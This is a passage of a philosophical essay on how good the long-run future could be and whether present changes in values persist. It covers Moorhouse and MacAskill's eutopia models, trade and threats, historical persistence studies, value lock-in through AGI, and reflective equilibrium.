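Moorhouse and MacAskill raise a similar worry from almost the opposite assumption. In *No Easy Eutopia*, they ask how good the future would be if people made no more effort than they do today to bring about the very best outcome, whatever that turned out to be. In this scenario, things can go wrong without anyone ruthlessly pursuing mistaken values, because the best outcomes are rare and few people are aiming at them.

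Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale puts extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. A best feasible future is one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go, according to a well-informed probability distribution. A future has a value of *p* if getting it for certain is as good as a gamble with a probability *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. Denying that a future is mostly great therefore means saying that a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better. They admit that this isn't intuitively obvious, and add that someone could think the gamble more valuable but still wrong to take, since it risks other people's lives.

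Because the scale is relative to the best feasible future, a future's score can also fall without anything in that future getting worse. If physicists discovered a way to make the best feasible future ten times better, every other future would score a tenth of what it did before.

Moorhouse and MacAskill test the idea on a future they call "common-sense utopia". At any time a hundred billion happy people live on Earth or beyond it, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature is recovering, and animals suffer very little. They argue that this future, though close to ideal on many views, could still contain a moral disaster that its inhabitants never notice. The inhabitants might own large numbers of conscious digital beings as property. Giving those beings the vote could also be a disaster, at least for anyone who thinks that specifically human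 values matter, because digital beings could multiply until they outvoted everyone else. The first settlers of other star systems might claim nearly all the resources anyone will ever have, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that some moral views would condemn any way of dividing them.

In their product model, with five independent factors between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03. They treat the 99.9th percentile, 0.48, as the best feasible future in this model, although their own definition sets a slightly higher bar. If the 99.99th percentile, 0.64, is used instead, a future needs half that score, 0.32, to be mostly great, and only about one in 160 reaches it.

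The assumption that the factors are independent is doubtful. A society that thinks carefully about animals might well think carefully about digital minds and population too, and a tyranny might get all of them wrong. The table shows how the five-factor model changes when some of its factors always match each other.

| How the five factors vary | Average value | 99.99th percentile | Share of futures that are mostly great |
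|---|---|---|---|
| All independently | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| Three together, and the other two together | 0.08 | 0.97 | 3.6% |
| All together | 0.17 | 1.00 | 13% |

Linking the factors makes mostly-great futures about twenty times more common, but they remain a minority even in the last row. The range of each factor matters more. If the five factors are independent but never fall below 0.8, roughly 95% of futures are mostly great. The pessimistic result therefore requires at least one factor to be low in most futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with six factors, five at 0.87 or higher and one at 0.03. The factors average 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

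Serious flaws seem to be common. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that today's world is a moral catastrophe on many views, though for different reasons. An opponent of abortion will point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and a cosmopolitan to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. But they claim only that the world has lost a significant fraction of its potential on each of these views. That claim would make a factor of 0.5 unsurprising but gives much less support to a factor of 0.03.

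### Unbounded and bounded views

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue for their conclusion without the product model, by considering the main ways value could depend on resources. On an unbounded linear view, such as the total view in population ethics, twice the resources put to the best use produce twice the value, without limit. They estimate that humanity could in principle affect 20 billion galaxies. On this view, a perfect civilisation that never left the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value, and common-sense utopia, which occupies one solar system, would achieve far less.

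Using all the galaxies is not enough either, because people would have to use them in nearly the best way. The authors think that the most valuable arrangements of matter produce far more value per unit of resources than almost any others. As evidence, they mention a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They also cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, though they suspect he was exaggerating. This is weak evidence for a claim about minds that nobody has yet designed. The argument again depends on how steeply value falls from the best use of resources to the next best, and a survey about people's memories can't measure that.

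Linear views imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. This implication leads some philosophers to reject these views.

One way to avoid this is to put an upper limit on value. But if the limit applies to the universe as a whole, it makes little difference, because in practice value is still linear in what humanity contributes. The universe is so large that it probably contains many other civilisations, and humanity's contribution would be a tiny addition to a huge total. Over such a small range, a curve that eventually flattens is nearly straight, just as a millionaire gets almost as much benefit from a second £10 as from the first.

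If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, and is low enough to be within reach, the result depends on how good and bad things are combined. Suppose that *x* star systems' worth of good things have a value of 1 − 2^(−*x*), so that a single common-sense utopia gets halfway to the limit of 1, and that bad things subtract from the total by the same formula. Now suppose that humanity settles all 10^22 reachable stars and everything goes well around all but one. Someone who applies the limit to the good and the bad separately gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which barely counts as a mostly great future. With two bad star systems the total falls to 0.25, so on this view almost any suffering, anywhere, is enough to spoil the future.

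Someone who subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit gets a value of almost exactly 1 in both cases. This is the bounded view that escapes the argument, since it allows a future to be mostly great with a good deal wrong in it. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. If a million galaxies of good things exactly cancel a million galaxies of bad ones, the total is 0, the same as extinction, but on this view adding a single common-sense utopia around one star makes the whole future mostly great.

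The same example shows that, on this view, a future can have flaws and still be mostly great, but a small change in values can reverse that judgement. Suppose somebody decides that bad things should count for one millionth more. The million bad galaxies now outweigh the good ones by the equivalent of one galaxy, which is more than a single solar system can offset, so the mostly-great future becomes worse than extinction.

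Few people are certain which of these views is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who gives a third of their confidence to an unbounded view, on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, and a third to each of two bounded views, on which it is worth 0.8. The average is 0.53, so common-sense utopia just counts as mostly great. But averaging assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views, which they call an arbitrary choice. On the methods they find more plausible, the gap is larger on the unbounded view, so that view affects the result more. In this example, changing how a person weighs moral views against each other, which is itself part of their fundamental values, can reverse their choice between a safe future and a gamble on a better one.

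### Trade and threats

People with different values can often share resources, although the argument so far has treated one group's success as another's loss. In Forethought's example, most people in a society want a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. If the majority take the Milky Way and the minority take every other galaxy, both groups get nearly everything they want.

People can also combine what they value. Suppose a hedonist cares only about bliss and a neighbour cares only about wisdom, and each controls half of the available resources. Working separately, each achieves half of the value they could imagine. If they jointly create beings who are both blissful and wise, and these lives are 90% as good as the ideal by each standard, each achieves 90%. Arguments like these led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the expected value of the future if humanity survives.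 In *What We Owe the Future* he put it at less than 1% of what it could be. According to Forethought, he later put it at nearly 10% and then settled on 5–10%.

But trade may help least where values are most alike. Forethought describes Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment. Claudia can trade with either of them because they want different things. Annie and Bob both want the same resources for worship, but no act of worship serves both gods. The two hedonists with different ideas of perfect pleasure would be in the same position if each thought the other's favourite nearly worthless. So people cannot count on trade to recover the value that a slight difference puts at risk.

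Linear views do badly here for a similar reason. Their holders always want more resources, and the best use of resources on one such view is unlikely to be much good on another. How much the holders of each view can achieve therefore depends mostly on how many resources they start with. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in *N* has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about ten in *N* of the people with linear preferences, because other people may want endless galaxies for selfish reasons. If *N* is 1,000, the altruists could expect about 1% of the resources that people with linear preferences compete for.

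Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, he has less to spend on what he values, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of what they have to people with fewer scruples.

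Executed threats could do great harm even if they are uncommon. On the bounded view that counts good and bad things separately, a single star system of deliberate cruelty could cancel half the value of everything else. Forethought concludes that if people carry out even a modest number of threats, a mostly-great future is likely only on the bounded view that subtracts bad from good before applying the limit, and only if bad things don't weigh much more heavily than good ones. If people can prevent such threats, trade could lead to a mostly-great future on both bounded views, though probably not on the linear ones.

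## Whether a change in values lasts

If the members put the two words back into the charter a year after removing them, their vote to remove them will only have redirected a handful of grants. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes a common objection to trying to improve the long-run future, that the effects of present actions "wash out" over long enough periods. People who make this objection often treat human extinction as an exception, and conclude that preventing it matters far more than improving values.

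How long a change in values lasts depends on how likely later events are to erase it. The table is based on the assumption that this chance is the same in every century.

| Chance of erasure per century | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | Chance of surviving 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% |

The risk of erasure reduces the expected value of later benefits just as a discount rate does, and a 10% risk per century has nearly the same effect as Stern's rate of 0.1% a year. But the risk is a forecast, not a value judgment, so even someone who cares equally about all generations has to allow for it.

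The objection also assumes that something pulls values back to where they were. Tarsney imagines a society whose values follow a random walk, getting better or worse with equal probability in each period. If a reform moves this society from 2 to 3 on a scale of moral quality, its expected position at every later date is one point higher than it would have been without the reform. Later random changes make this effect harder to see, but they don't reduce it on average. The effect fades only if a steady force, such as self-interest or economic pressure, draws values back towards a fixed level.

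### Whether the change would have come anyway

A reform also stops making a difference once somebody would have made it anyway. Suppose a reform has a 1% chance of being lost each century, and that without it, someone else would have had a 10% chance of introducing it each century. The reform will probably last a thousand years, but the difference it makes has only a 32% chance of lasting that long.

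The framework of significance, persistence and contingency separates these two questions. Persistence is how long a feature lasts, and contingency is the fraction of that time that depends on the event. MacAskill and colleagues average significance over the added time only, which matters when the feature is worth more in some periods than in others. Suppose the trust makes open grants in four successive periods, where they are worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, but without the vote would have made them only in the second and third. The vote adds the first and last periods, worth 9 units in total. Persistence is 4, contingency is one half and significance is 4.5, and their product is 9. Averaging over all four periods would give a significance of 3.75 and a product of only 7.5.

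Uncertainty makes the framework easier to misuse, because the average of a product is not usually the product of the averages. Suppose the town might be either hostile to the members' amendment or warming to the idea. If it is hostile, the amendment lasts 10 years and nobody else would have made it (a contingency of 1). If it is warming, the amendment lasts 100 years but would have come 10 years later anyway (a contingency of 0.1). Either way, the vote adds 10 years of open grants. But if the two cases are equally likely, the average persistence is 55 years and the average contingency is 0.55, and multiplying them gives about 30 years. This error is easy to make with moral reforms, since the ones that last may do so because many people were already starting to accept them.

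Wording can also outlast the value behind it. Jakob (2022), in *Visualizations of the significance*, retells MacAskill's example of Scotscare, a charity for Scots in London. When it began, Scots there were poor and faced discrimination. That is no longer true, but the charity still serves Scots, though its founders would presumably now want it to do something else. If they cared about Scots only because Scots were in need, the charity has kept the derived value of helping Scots but lost the fundamental value of helping people in need.

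### How much persistence is enough

Tarsney's model shows how much can depend on the rate of erasure. A philanthropist has $1 million to give away. Spending it on public health in poor countries would buy 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on reducing the risk of extinction would raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by *p*, which Tarsney deliberately sets very low, at 2 in 100 trillion. The value of the second option is

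*p* × sum over all later times *t* of *v*(*t*) × *e*^(−*rt*)

Here *v*(*t*) is how much better it is at time *t* for a civilization to exist than not, and *r* is the yearly rate of events that make the original difference irrelevant. These events include later catastrophes that would destroy the civilization and, if humanity had died out, the arrival of a replacement. The table gives the value of reducing extinction risk as a multiple of the value of the public health grant.

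| *r* per year | Rough chance per century | If humanity settles other stars | If it stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10% | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 33,000 | 0.001 |

With space settlement, reducing *r* from 0.001 to 0.0001 changes the longer-term option from nearly worthless to the better of the two. The effect is this large because a civilization spreading in all directions grows with the cube of time, so one that lasts ten times as long fills about a thousand times the volume. The two options are equal when *r* is 0.000135, or about 1.3% a century. If civilization stays on Earth, *r* would have to fall to 0.000000012 for them to be equal, roughly a one in 800,000 chance per century.

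These thresholds depend heavily on the other assumptions. If *p* is one in ten billion and the solar system eventually supports a hundred times as much value as it does today, reducing extinction risk is better even without space settlement, provided *r* is below about 0.006, or 45% a century. Tarsney also points out that we don't have to choose a single value of *r*. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that humanity settles the stars and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance that *r* is a millionth or less. Those chances alone make the longer-term option at least 47 times better than the public health grant. He is uneasy about this result because it relies on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

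Tarsney expects *r* to be higher for reforming values and institutions than for preventing extinction, because such reforms seem easier to undo, and easier to achieve later if the first attempt fails. But a campaign might have a much better chance of changing a society's values than 2 in 100 trillion, so a higher *r* doesn't settle which kind of work is more valuable.

Extinction may also be less of an exception than the wash-out objection supposes. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that, if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at around 50%. On those figures, the region would stay empty in only about a quarter of cases. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives there, and anyone who thinks that matters is already judging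 how good different civilizations would be.

### Evidence from history

Economists have looked for traces of old events in people's attitudes today. The economist Ester Boserup hypothesized that plough farming shaped ideas about gender. Ploughing takes a lot of upper-body strength, so in societies that used the plough, men did most of the fieldwork while women worked at home. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, found that descendants of these societies have less equal gender norms today, as measured by their stated attitudes and by women's participation in work, politics and business.

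Societies that already favoured men might have been quicker to adopt the plough. To address this, Alesina and colleagues used differences in how well the land and climate suited crops that benefit from ploughing, and got similar results. Among immigrants' children who were born and raised in the United States, they also found less equal beliefs about men and women in those whose ancestors had used the plough. This suggests that families pass on the norms, since everyone in the comparison lived with much the same laws and job markets.

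*The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nunn and Wantchekon, 2011) combined a survey of more than 20,000 people in 17 African countries with records of how many slaves traders had taken from each ethnic group. People whose groups had been heavily raided trusted their neighbours, their relatives and their local government less. To test whether the slave trade caused this, Nunn and Wantchekon used each group's historical distance from the coast, where traders loaded the ships. They concluded that most of the effect came through people's own norms and beliefs, and less through weaker institutions where those people lived.

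*Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) covers the longest period, nearly six centuries. During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many German towns blamed Jews for the plague and murdered them. In the 1920s, attacks on Jews were about six times as likely in those towns as in towns that had Jewish communities but no record of such massacres. The difference persisted even though many towns had expelled their Jews for centuries in between. It was smaller in towns with a lot of trade or immigration, which suggests that contact with outsiders weakens such attitudes.

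Together these studies suggest that differences in attitudes can last for centuries, but they don't show that most do, since researchers have more reason to publish on traits that survived. They also don't measure the rate of erasure precisely enough for Tarsney's purposes. If 50% of differences were erased each century, less than 2% would survive six centuries, so a clear trace after that long is evidence against rates that high. But 53% would survive at 10% a century and 94% at 1%, and a few cases of survival aren't enough to distinguish between those two rates.

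It is also unclear how many of these attitudes are fundamental values. Mistrust is largely a belief about how other people will behave, and it is reasonable for someone whose neighbours might sell them into slavery. Nobody in the three cases set out to produce the lasting effect. Farmers adopted the plough to grow more food, so the result is little evidence of whether the effects of a deliberate attempt to change gender norms would last as long.

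### Doubts about the statistics

Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, argued that many findings of this kind could be statistical accidents. Places near each other tend to be alike in most respects, so they don't provide independent evidence. Suppose a researcher studies 300 towns in ten regions, and all 30 towns in each region are identical. The researcher really has only ten observations. With ten observations, chance might produce a relationship at least as strong as the one found about a third of the time. If the researcher treated the towns as 300 independent observations, the probability of that would appear to be less than one in a hundred million.

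Kelly tested this on 27 published studies. He replaced the historical cause in each with random numbers that varied smoothly from place to place, as real geography does. In most of the studies, these numbers often explained the modern outcome better than the real history did. In later work, he added simple controls for broad geographical trends, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

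Some designs are less vulnerable to this problem. Voigtländer and Voth compared towns that are close together, which removes many of the regional differences that worry Kelly. Comparing immigrants' children removes the influence of where people live now, but not of where their families came from. Plough societies clustered in Europe and Asia, so their descendants share other things besides a history of ploughing. Using crop suitability and distance from the coast helps less than one might expect, because these also vary smoothly across the map. Kelly's results make it hard to rely on the estimated size of old attitudes' effect today, or on the very high confidence some studies report, but they don't show that there is no effect.

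### Whether slavery would have ended anyway

The abolition of slavery is a better test of the argument, because abolitionists set out to change how others thought. In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a committee in London to campaign against the slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it voted to free about 800,000 people in British colonies.

Abolition was expensive, which is one reason to think the campaign was decisive. The historian Seymour Drescher argued in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade and the sugar colonies were still profitable when Parliament acted against them. The government paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, around 40% of its yearly spending. Kaufmann and Pape estimated in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) that Britain's campaign against the trade cost it about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty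 years. The Netherlands, which was also rich and commercial but had no comparable popular movement, kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863.

The opposing case goes back to Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), which argued that the sugar colonies were in decline and that industrial capitalism no longer needed them. Drescher's evidence seriously weakens that account, but political explanations don't depend on Williams's account. Enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves in a revolution that began in 1791, without help from the Quakers in London. A revolt by tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica in 1831–32 convinced many in Britain that slavery could not continue safely, and the Reform Act of 1832 removed many of the planters' allies from Parliament. These events might have led to abolition without the committee, or they might have done so only because the campaign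 had already turned opinion against the planters.

Later abolitions are poor evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Brazil ended slavery in 1888, but only after decades of British pressure, including naval action against slave ships. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union later showed that industrial economies can use forced labour, when they put millions of people to work in camps.

How contingent abolition was depends on what would have happened without the campaign against slavery. Suppose abolition lasts for 1,000 years. If it would have come 50 years later without the campaign, its contingency is 0.05. If there was also an even chance that it would not have come at all in that time, its contingency is 0.525, about ten times as much. The evidence that campaigners affected the timing in Britain is fairly good, but the claim that slavery might still be widespread without them is hard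 to test because nobody can rerun history. Even a delay would have mattered. If the number of enslaved people had stayed the same, 50 more years of slavery in the British colonies would have meant 40 million years of life without freedom.

### How values could become locked in

MacAskill thinks the past instability of values is a poor guide to their future. Values could still settle, as a roulette ball always does after moving unpredictably around the spinning wheel. He argues that values have kept changing because rulers die, cannot determine what their successors will care about, and cannot build institutions that reliably follow their wishes. New technology might remove all three limits.

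He takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. Values are locked in when all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller range than before and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Their values can still change within that range, and they may even be able to leave it, as long as they almost certainly won't.

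The first mechanism depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. A government that dominated the world could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the army and police, and store copies in many places so that no single disaster could destroy it. If later versions drifted from their original goals, the government could reload the first copy and check them against it. Forethought compares this to a Supreme Court that could ask Madison and Hamilton what they had meant in the US Constitution.

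Rulers might also stop dying. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s and filling the army and the Politburo with copies of himself. Even mortal rulers could keep their values in power by designing the next generation to share them, and such a regime would need little repression because nobody would want to rebel. In a free society, parents who used the same technology to choose their children's values might end moral progress, if that progress happens partly because young people grow up without their elders' prejudices.

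People may also become able to edit their own beliefs and desires. A zealot could make their faith immune to evidence, or give themselves a desire to obey a certain teacher and a desire to keep it. If such people hold power for a very long time, a small difference in their initial choices could determine what they value from then on.

Other developments would remove the shocks that have overturned regimes. A society that had discovered nearly everything would face no disruptive inventions, and a world government would have no foreign rivals. Even without a world government, star systems might be so much easier to defend than to attack that the first to claim them could keep them indefinitely.

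Lock-in can happen in stages. A world government that was secure for only 10 years could use them to secure itself for the next 20, and use those to secure the following 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If it is possible, the table at the start of this section is wrong to assume that the risk of erasure stays constant. A regime with a 10% chance of falling in every period is certain to fall eventually, but if that chance halves after each period, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already have done something like this. Their liberal values have lasted, in modified form, for about 250 years, and could last far longer if the United States is first to build superintelligent AI and has it enforce institutions based on those values.

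MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely the possible values are spread around their average, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking over. The figure is his personal judgement, and he doesn't calculate it from the separate mechanisms. It is also less dramatic than some of his examples. Reducing the variance by a third reduces the standard deviation by only about 18%, so most of the uncertainty about how well things will go would remain in 2100.

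### Rulers, competition and the present

The economist Robin Hanson argues in his Overcoming Bias review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that *What We Owe the Future* conflates two ways values might stop changing. A power with stable values could take over the world and forbid any departure from them, or many groups could compete until the values that help their holders survive and spread become the most common.

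If a ruler takes over, the outcome depends on that ruler's values, so a small correction to them beforehand could matter for as long as the regime lasts. If competition decides the outcome, many different starting points may lead to the same result. Unless kindness helps it compete, a group that starts out slightly kinder than its rivals will either lose that extra kindness or fall behind. Values would eventually become stable, but the correction would have disappeared long before then. The correction could survive if several sets of values were each hard to displace once common, because early differences might then decide which set prevailed.

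Hanson also doubts that immortality makes values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any of their members, and their values still change. Software doesn't age, but programmers keep altering it and it stops working as the systems around it change. The AGI that checks itself against stored copies is a partial answer, since ordinary institutions have no such check. But somebody still has to specify the original goals and keep control of the checking. Hanson adds that even a power that ruled Earth indefinitely would probably meet competing aliens in about a billion years.

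MacAskill's case for acting now also requires values to be unusually easy to change today. Eric Schliesser, reviewing the book for Crooked Timber, objects that it gives no measure of how malleable a society is and little evidence that ours is especially so. The book even describes the modern world as culturally homogeneous compared with China's Hundred Schools of Thought, a period of great philosophical variety. Schliesser points out that this was also the era of the Warring States, when no empire was strong enough to impose one view. He suspects that such variety depends more on political institutions than on technology.

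Schliesser also notes that *AGI and Lock-in* starts its argument with most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up a permanent institution, which he thinks amounts to assuming world peace. MacAskill's later essay doesn't rely on such an agreement, because a country with a small lead in AI might become dominant and impose its own institutions. That fits Schliesser's observation that most of the book's examples of long-lasting value systems resulted from conquest, which gives little reason to hope that the values that last will be good ones.

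In an earlier paper, *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) disputed Derek Parfit's claim that "we live during the hinge of history", arguing that this era is very unlikely to be so unusually influential. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that MacAskill's definition of an influential time was ambiguous, and criticised both of his arguments. A correction made now could last even if this is not the most influential century of all, but only if people can still change the values in question today and later generations won't simply change them back.

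MacAskill would like humanity to spend a long time, perhaps centuries, reflecting before it does anything irreversible. He accepts that this would mean locking in some institutions, including limits on how far one country or culture can outgrow the others, to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson thinks this plan could cause the lock-in it is meant to prevent, because any authority strong enough to hold back competition for centuries would also be strong enough to make its own values permanent.

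## Revising values through individual reflection

MacAskill's hope for centuries of reflection would be misplaced if reflection couldn't change what people care about for its own sake. On an old view, usually credited to David Hume, it can't, because reason can show people how to get what they want but not what to want for its own sake. Someone who values money as a means to happiness may learn that more of it won't make them happy, but it is hard to see what they could learn that would make them stop valuing happiness.

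This argument works best for an agent with one precise aim. A machine whose only aim is to make paperclips has no other aim by which to criticise that one. People have many fundamental values, as well as opinions about particular cases and rules for weighing competing considerations. When these conflict, a person can revise one based on the others.

### Reflective equilibrium

Nelson Goodman described the method for logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). People change a rule of inference if it leads to a conclusion they refuse to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to change. John Rawls applied the method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its end point reflective equilibrium. He started from "considered judgements", the moral opinions that people hold with confidence when they are calm and have nothing to gain from the answer.

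Suppose Maria gives a stranger abroad one hundredth of the weight she gives a stranger nearby. She would pay up to £5,000 to save a child dying in front of her, so she would pay up to £50 to save one on another continent. A charity could save a child there for £3,000, so she doesn't donate.

The discount is one of her fundamental values, because she would keep it even if she were certain the money would reach the child.

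One day she reads *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), in which Peter Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Almost everyone agrees that he ought to wade in, even though he will muddy his clothes. Singer explains this with the principle that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. The principle applies regardless of distance, so it also covers a starving child abroad.

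Maria is sure that letting the child in the pond drown would be wrong, even if the rescue cost her £3,000. She also thinks it is acceptable to keep £3,000 rather than give it to the charity. She can hold both judgements only if some difference between the cases justifies them, so she tests the possible differences one at a time.

1. Distance. She imagines watching a foreign pond on a live camera, with a button that releases a raft and charges her £3,000. She thinks she would have to press it, so distance alone can't be the difference.
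2. Other people who could help. If ten bystanders stood around the pond doing nothing, she thinks she would still have to wade in.
3. Need that never ends. If a child fell into the pond every day, she doesn't think she would have to pay £3,000 a day until she had nothing left. This difference passes the test, but it supports a limit on her total sacrifice and gives her no reason to discount foreigners.

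Maria decides to give strangers equal weight wherever they live, and to give away up to a tenth of her income. She checks this against her other opinions, adjusts whatever doesn't fit, and is in equilibrium when nothing is left to adjust. She has changed a fundamental value, her rule for weighing people against each other, without learning anything new about charities. She changed it because she trusted her judgement about a button more than her old rule.

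Whether her revision changes what she does depends less on its size than on the weight she ends up giving a distant child. She will pay £3,000 only if that weight is at least 0.6 of a nearby child's. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.5 would not change her choice, but raising it from 0.59 to 0.61 would.

Her friend Tom starts with the same opinions but is more confident that he may keep his money than that he must press the button. He decides that the duty to rescue covers only people he meets in person, and he keeps the discount. His opinions now fit together as well as Maria's do. Each of them had to give something up to be consistent, but consistency alone didn't determine what it had to be.

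Rawls later distinguished a narrow equilibrium, which only makes a person's existing opinions consistent, from a wide one, which also accounts for rival theories and the arguments for them. Reaching a wide equilibrium would require Tom to consider why meeting someone in person should matter so much, though he might still find his own answer good enough.

Computer models suggest that Maria and Tom's case is not a rare exception. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) found that a formal model of the method increased agreement but did not produce a unique result. Freivogel takes this as a reason to accept that several views can be justified, but not that any view can be. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a model in which every agent is certain to reach its own equilibrium, yet it was "surprisingly difficult"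 for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria. The two findings are compatible because people in a group can come to agree more and still hold many different views. Both models use simplified agents, so they show what the method permits but not how far apart real people would end up.

Rawls hoped that citizens with different religions and philosophies would each come, through their own reflection, to accept the same political idea of justice, though not the same whole morality. Lohse (2023), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, points out that Rawls did not examine in detail when this would be possible or likely. Even if it happened, Maria and Tom could share a constitution and still disagree about foreign children.

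### The fully informed self

Reflective equilibrium starts from whatever opinions a person has. Other philosophers defined a person's good, or value in general, by what people would want under better conditions.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his term for picturing the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly. For example, a man who grew up poor may hoard money long after he has plenty. If picturing his real circumstances often enough would make the urge fade, it is irrational by Brandt's test. Brandt wanted the test to rely on facts and logic, without assuming any values.

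In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. Railton asks what the informed person would want for the actual person, rather than for himself, because the two have different needs. A fully informed Lonnie would not need a guidebook, for example, but he would want the actual Lonnie to carry one.

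David Lewis argued in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) that to value something is to want to want it. An addict who wishes the craving would go away desires the drug but does not value it. On Lewis's account, something is a value if "we" would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible, and he left open how many people "we" includes. Michael Smith, by contrast, argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that when people talk about what there is reason to do, they presuppose that fully rational people would all end up with the same desires about it, and that there are no such reasons if fully rational people would not agree in this way.

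David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) raised the problem that one mind may be unable to hold all the information such accounts require. To compare a monk's life with a soldier's, the informed self needs to know what each is like from the inside, and a description may not be enough. Living both lives in turn doesn't solve this, because a former soldier can't experience the monastery the way someone who has known nothing else would. Erasing the memory of each life before starting the next would keep the experiences separate, but the informed self must eventually recall and compare them, and by then it may see each one differently.

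Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), added that what people can appreciate depends on their character. A cautious person and a reckless one learn different things from the same climb. A person changed enough to appreciate everything might be so unlike their original self that the original self would have no reason to take their advice.

These objections have little force in Lonnie's case, since any informed version of him would advise him not to drink the milk. They have more force when two sets of fundamental values differ only slightly. Different informed versions of Maria may agree that foreign children matter but disagree about whether a child abroad counts 0.59 or 0.61 times as much as one nearby.

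### Whether reflection shrinks or enlarges differences

Forethought argues that although people agree about a good deal today, this is weak evidence that they would agree about nearly everything if they thought for longer. It compares them to two walkers who start from the same spot. The walkers must still be close together after 10 metres, but they could be far apart after 100 miles. If their paths differ by one degree, they will be 17 cm apart after 10 metres and 2.8 km apart after 100 miles.

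The comparison assumes that each walker keeps going in one direction. In a footnote, Forethought instead models reflection as random movement on a flat surface, where the distance between two people grows with the square root of time. A third possibility is a basin, where every path leads down to the same point. The table compares the three models using one-metre steps. In the last row, the walkers start one metre apart and each step halves the gap.

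| How reflection moves people | Typical gap after 10 steps | After 100 miles of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Straight paths one degree apart | 17 cm | 2.8 km |
| Independent random walks | 4.5 m | 570 m |
| A basin | 1 mm | None |

Random walkers are further apart at first, but the straight paths overtake them after about 6.6 km.

A growing gap between two people does not show that the effects of a small correction grow. Suppose someone moves a random walker one metre to the left at the start, and the walker then takes the same steps it would have taken anyway. It finishes one metre to the left of where it would have finished. Other walkers may by then be half a kilometre away, but the correction did not cause that distance. Of the three models, only straight paths enlarge a correction, and only if it changes the walker's direction rather than the starting point.

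Maria and Tom suggest a fourth picture, with several valleys. Suppose a stretch of ground is 1,000 metres long, with a ridge across the middle and a valley floor at each end. Moving someone one metre usually makes no difference, because they roll down to the same floor. But someone within a metre of the ridge may end up 1,000 metres from where they would have been. If people are equally likely to start anywhere, a one-metre push towards one end carries one person in 1,000 over the ridge, so the average effect is still one metre. A small correction could then be enormously important for a few people and useless for the rest, and nobody knows where the ridges are.

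It is hard to tell from history which picture is right, because people can come to agree for reasons other than reflection. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a divine revelation against it after heavy pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Forethought uses the case to show that outward conformity can turn into real belief with little reflection. Values also may not be converging at all. Jackson and Medvedev's *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) found that over 40 years a gap had opened between Western countries and the rest of the world on questions such as divorce and homosexuality. Forethought mentions the finding but has not checked it, and warns that the result may depend on which values researchers measure.

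### Non-convergent reflection and value fragility

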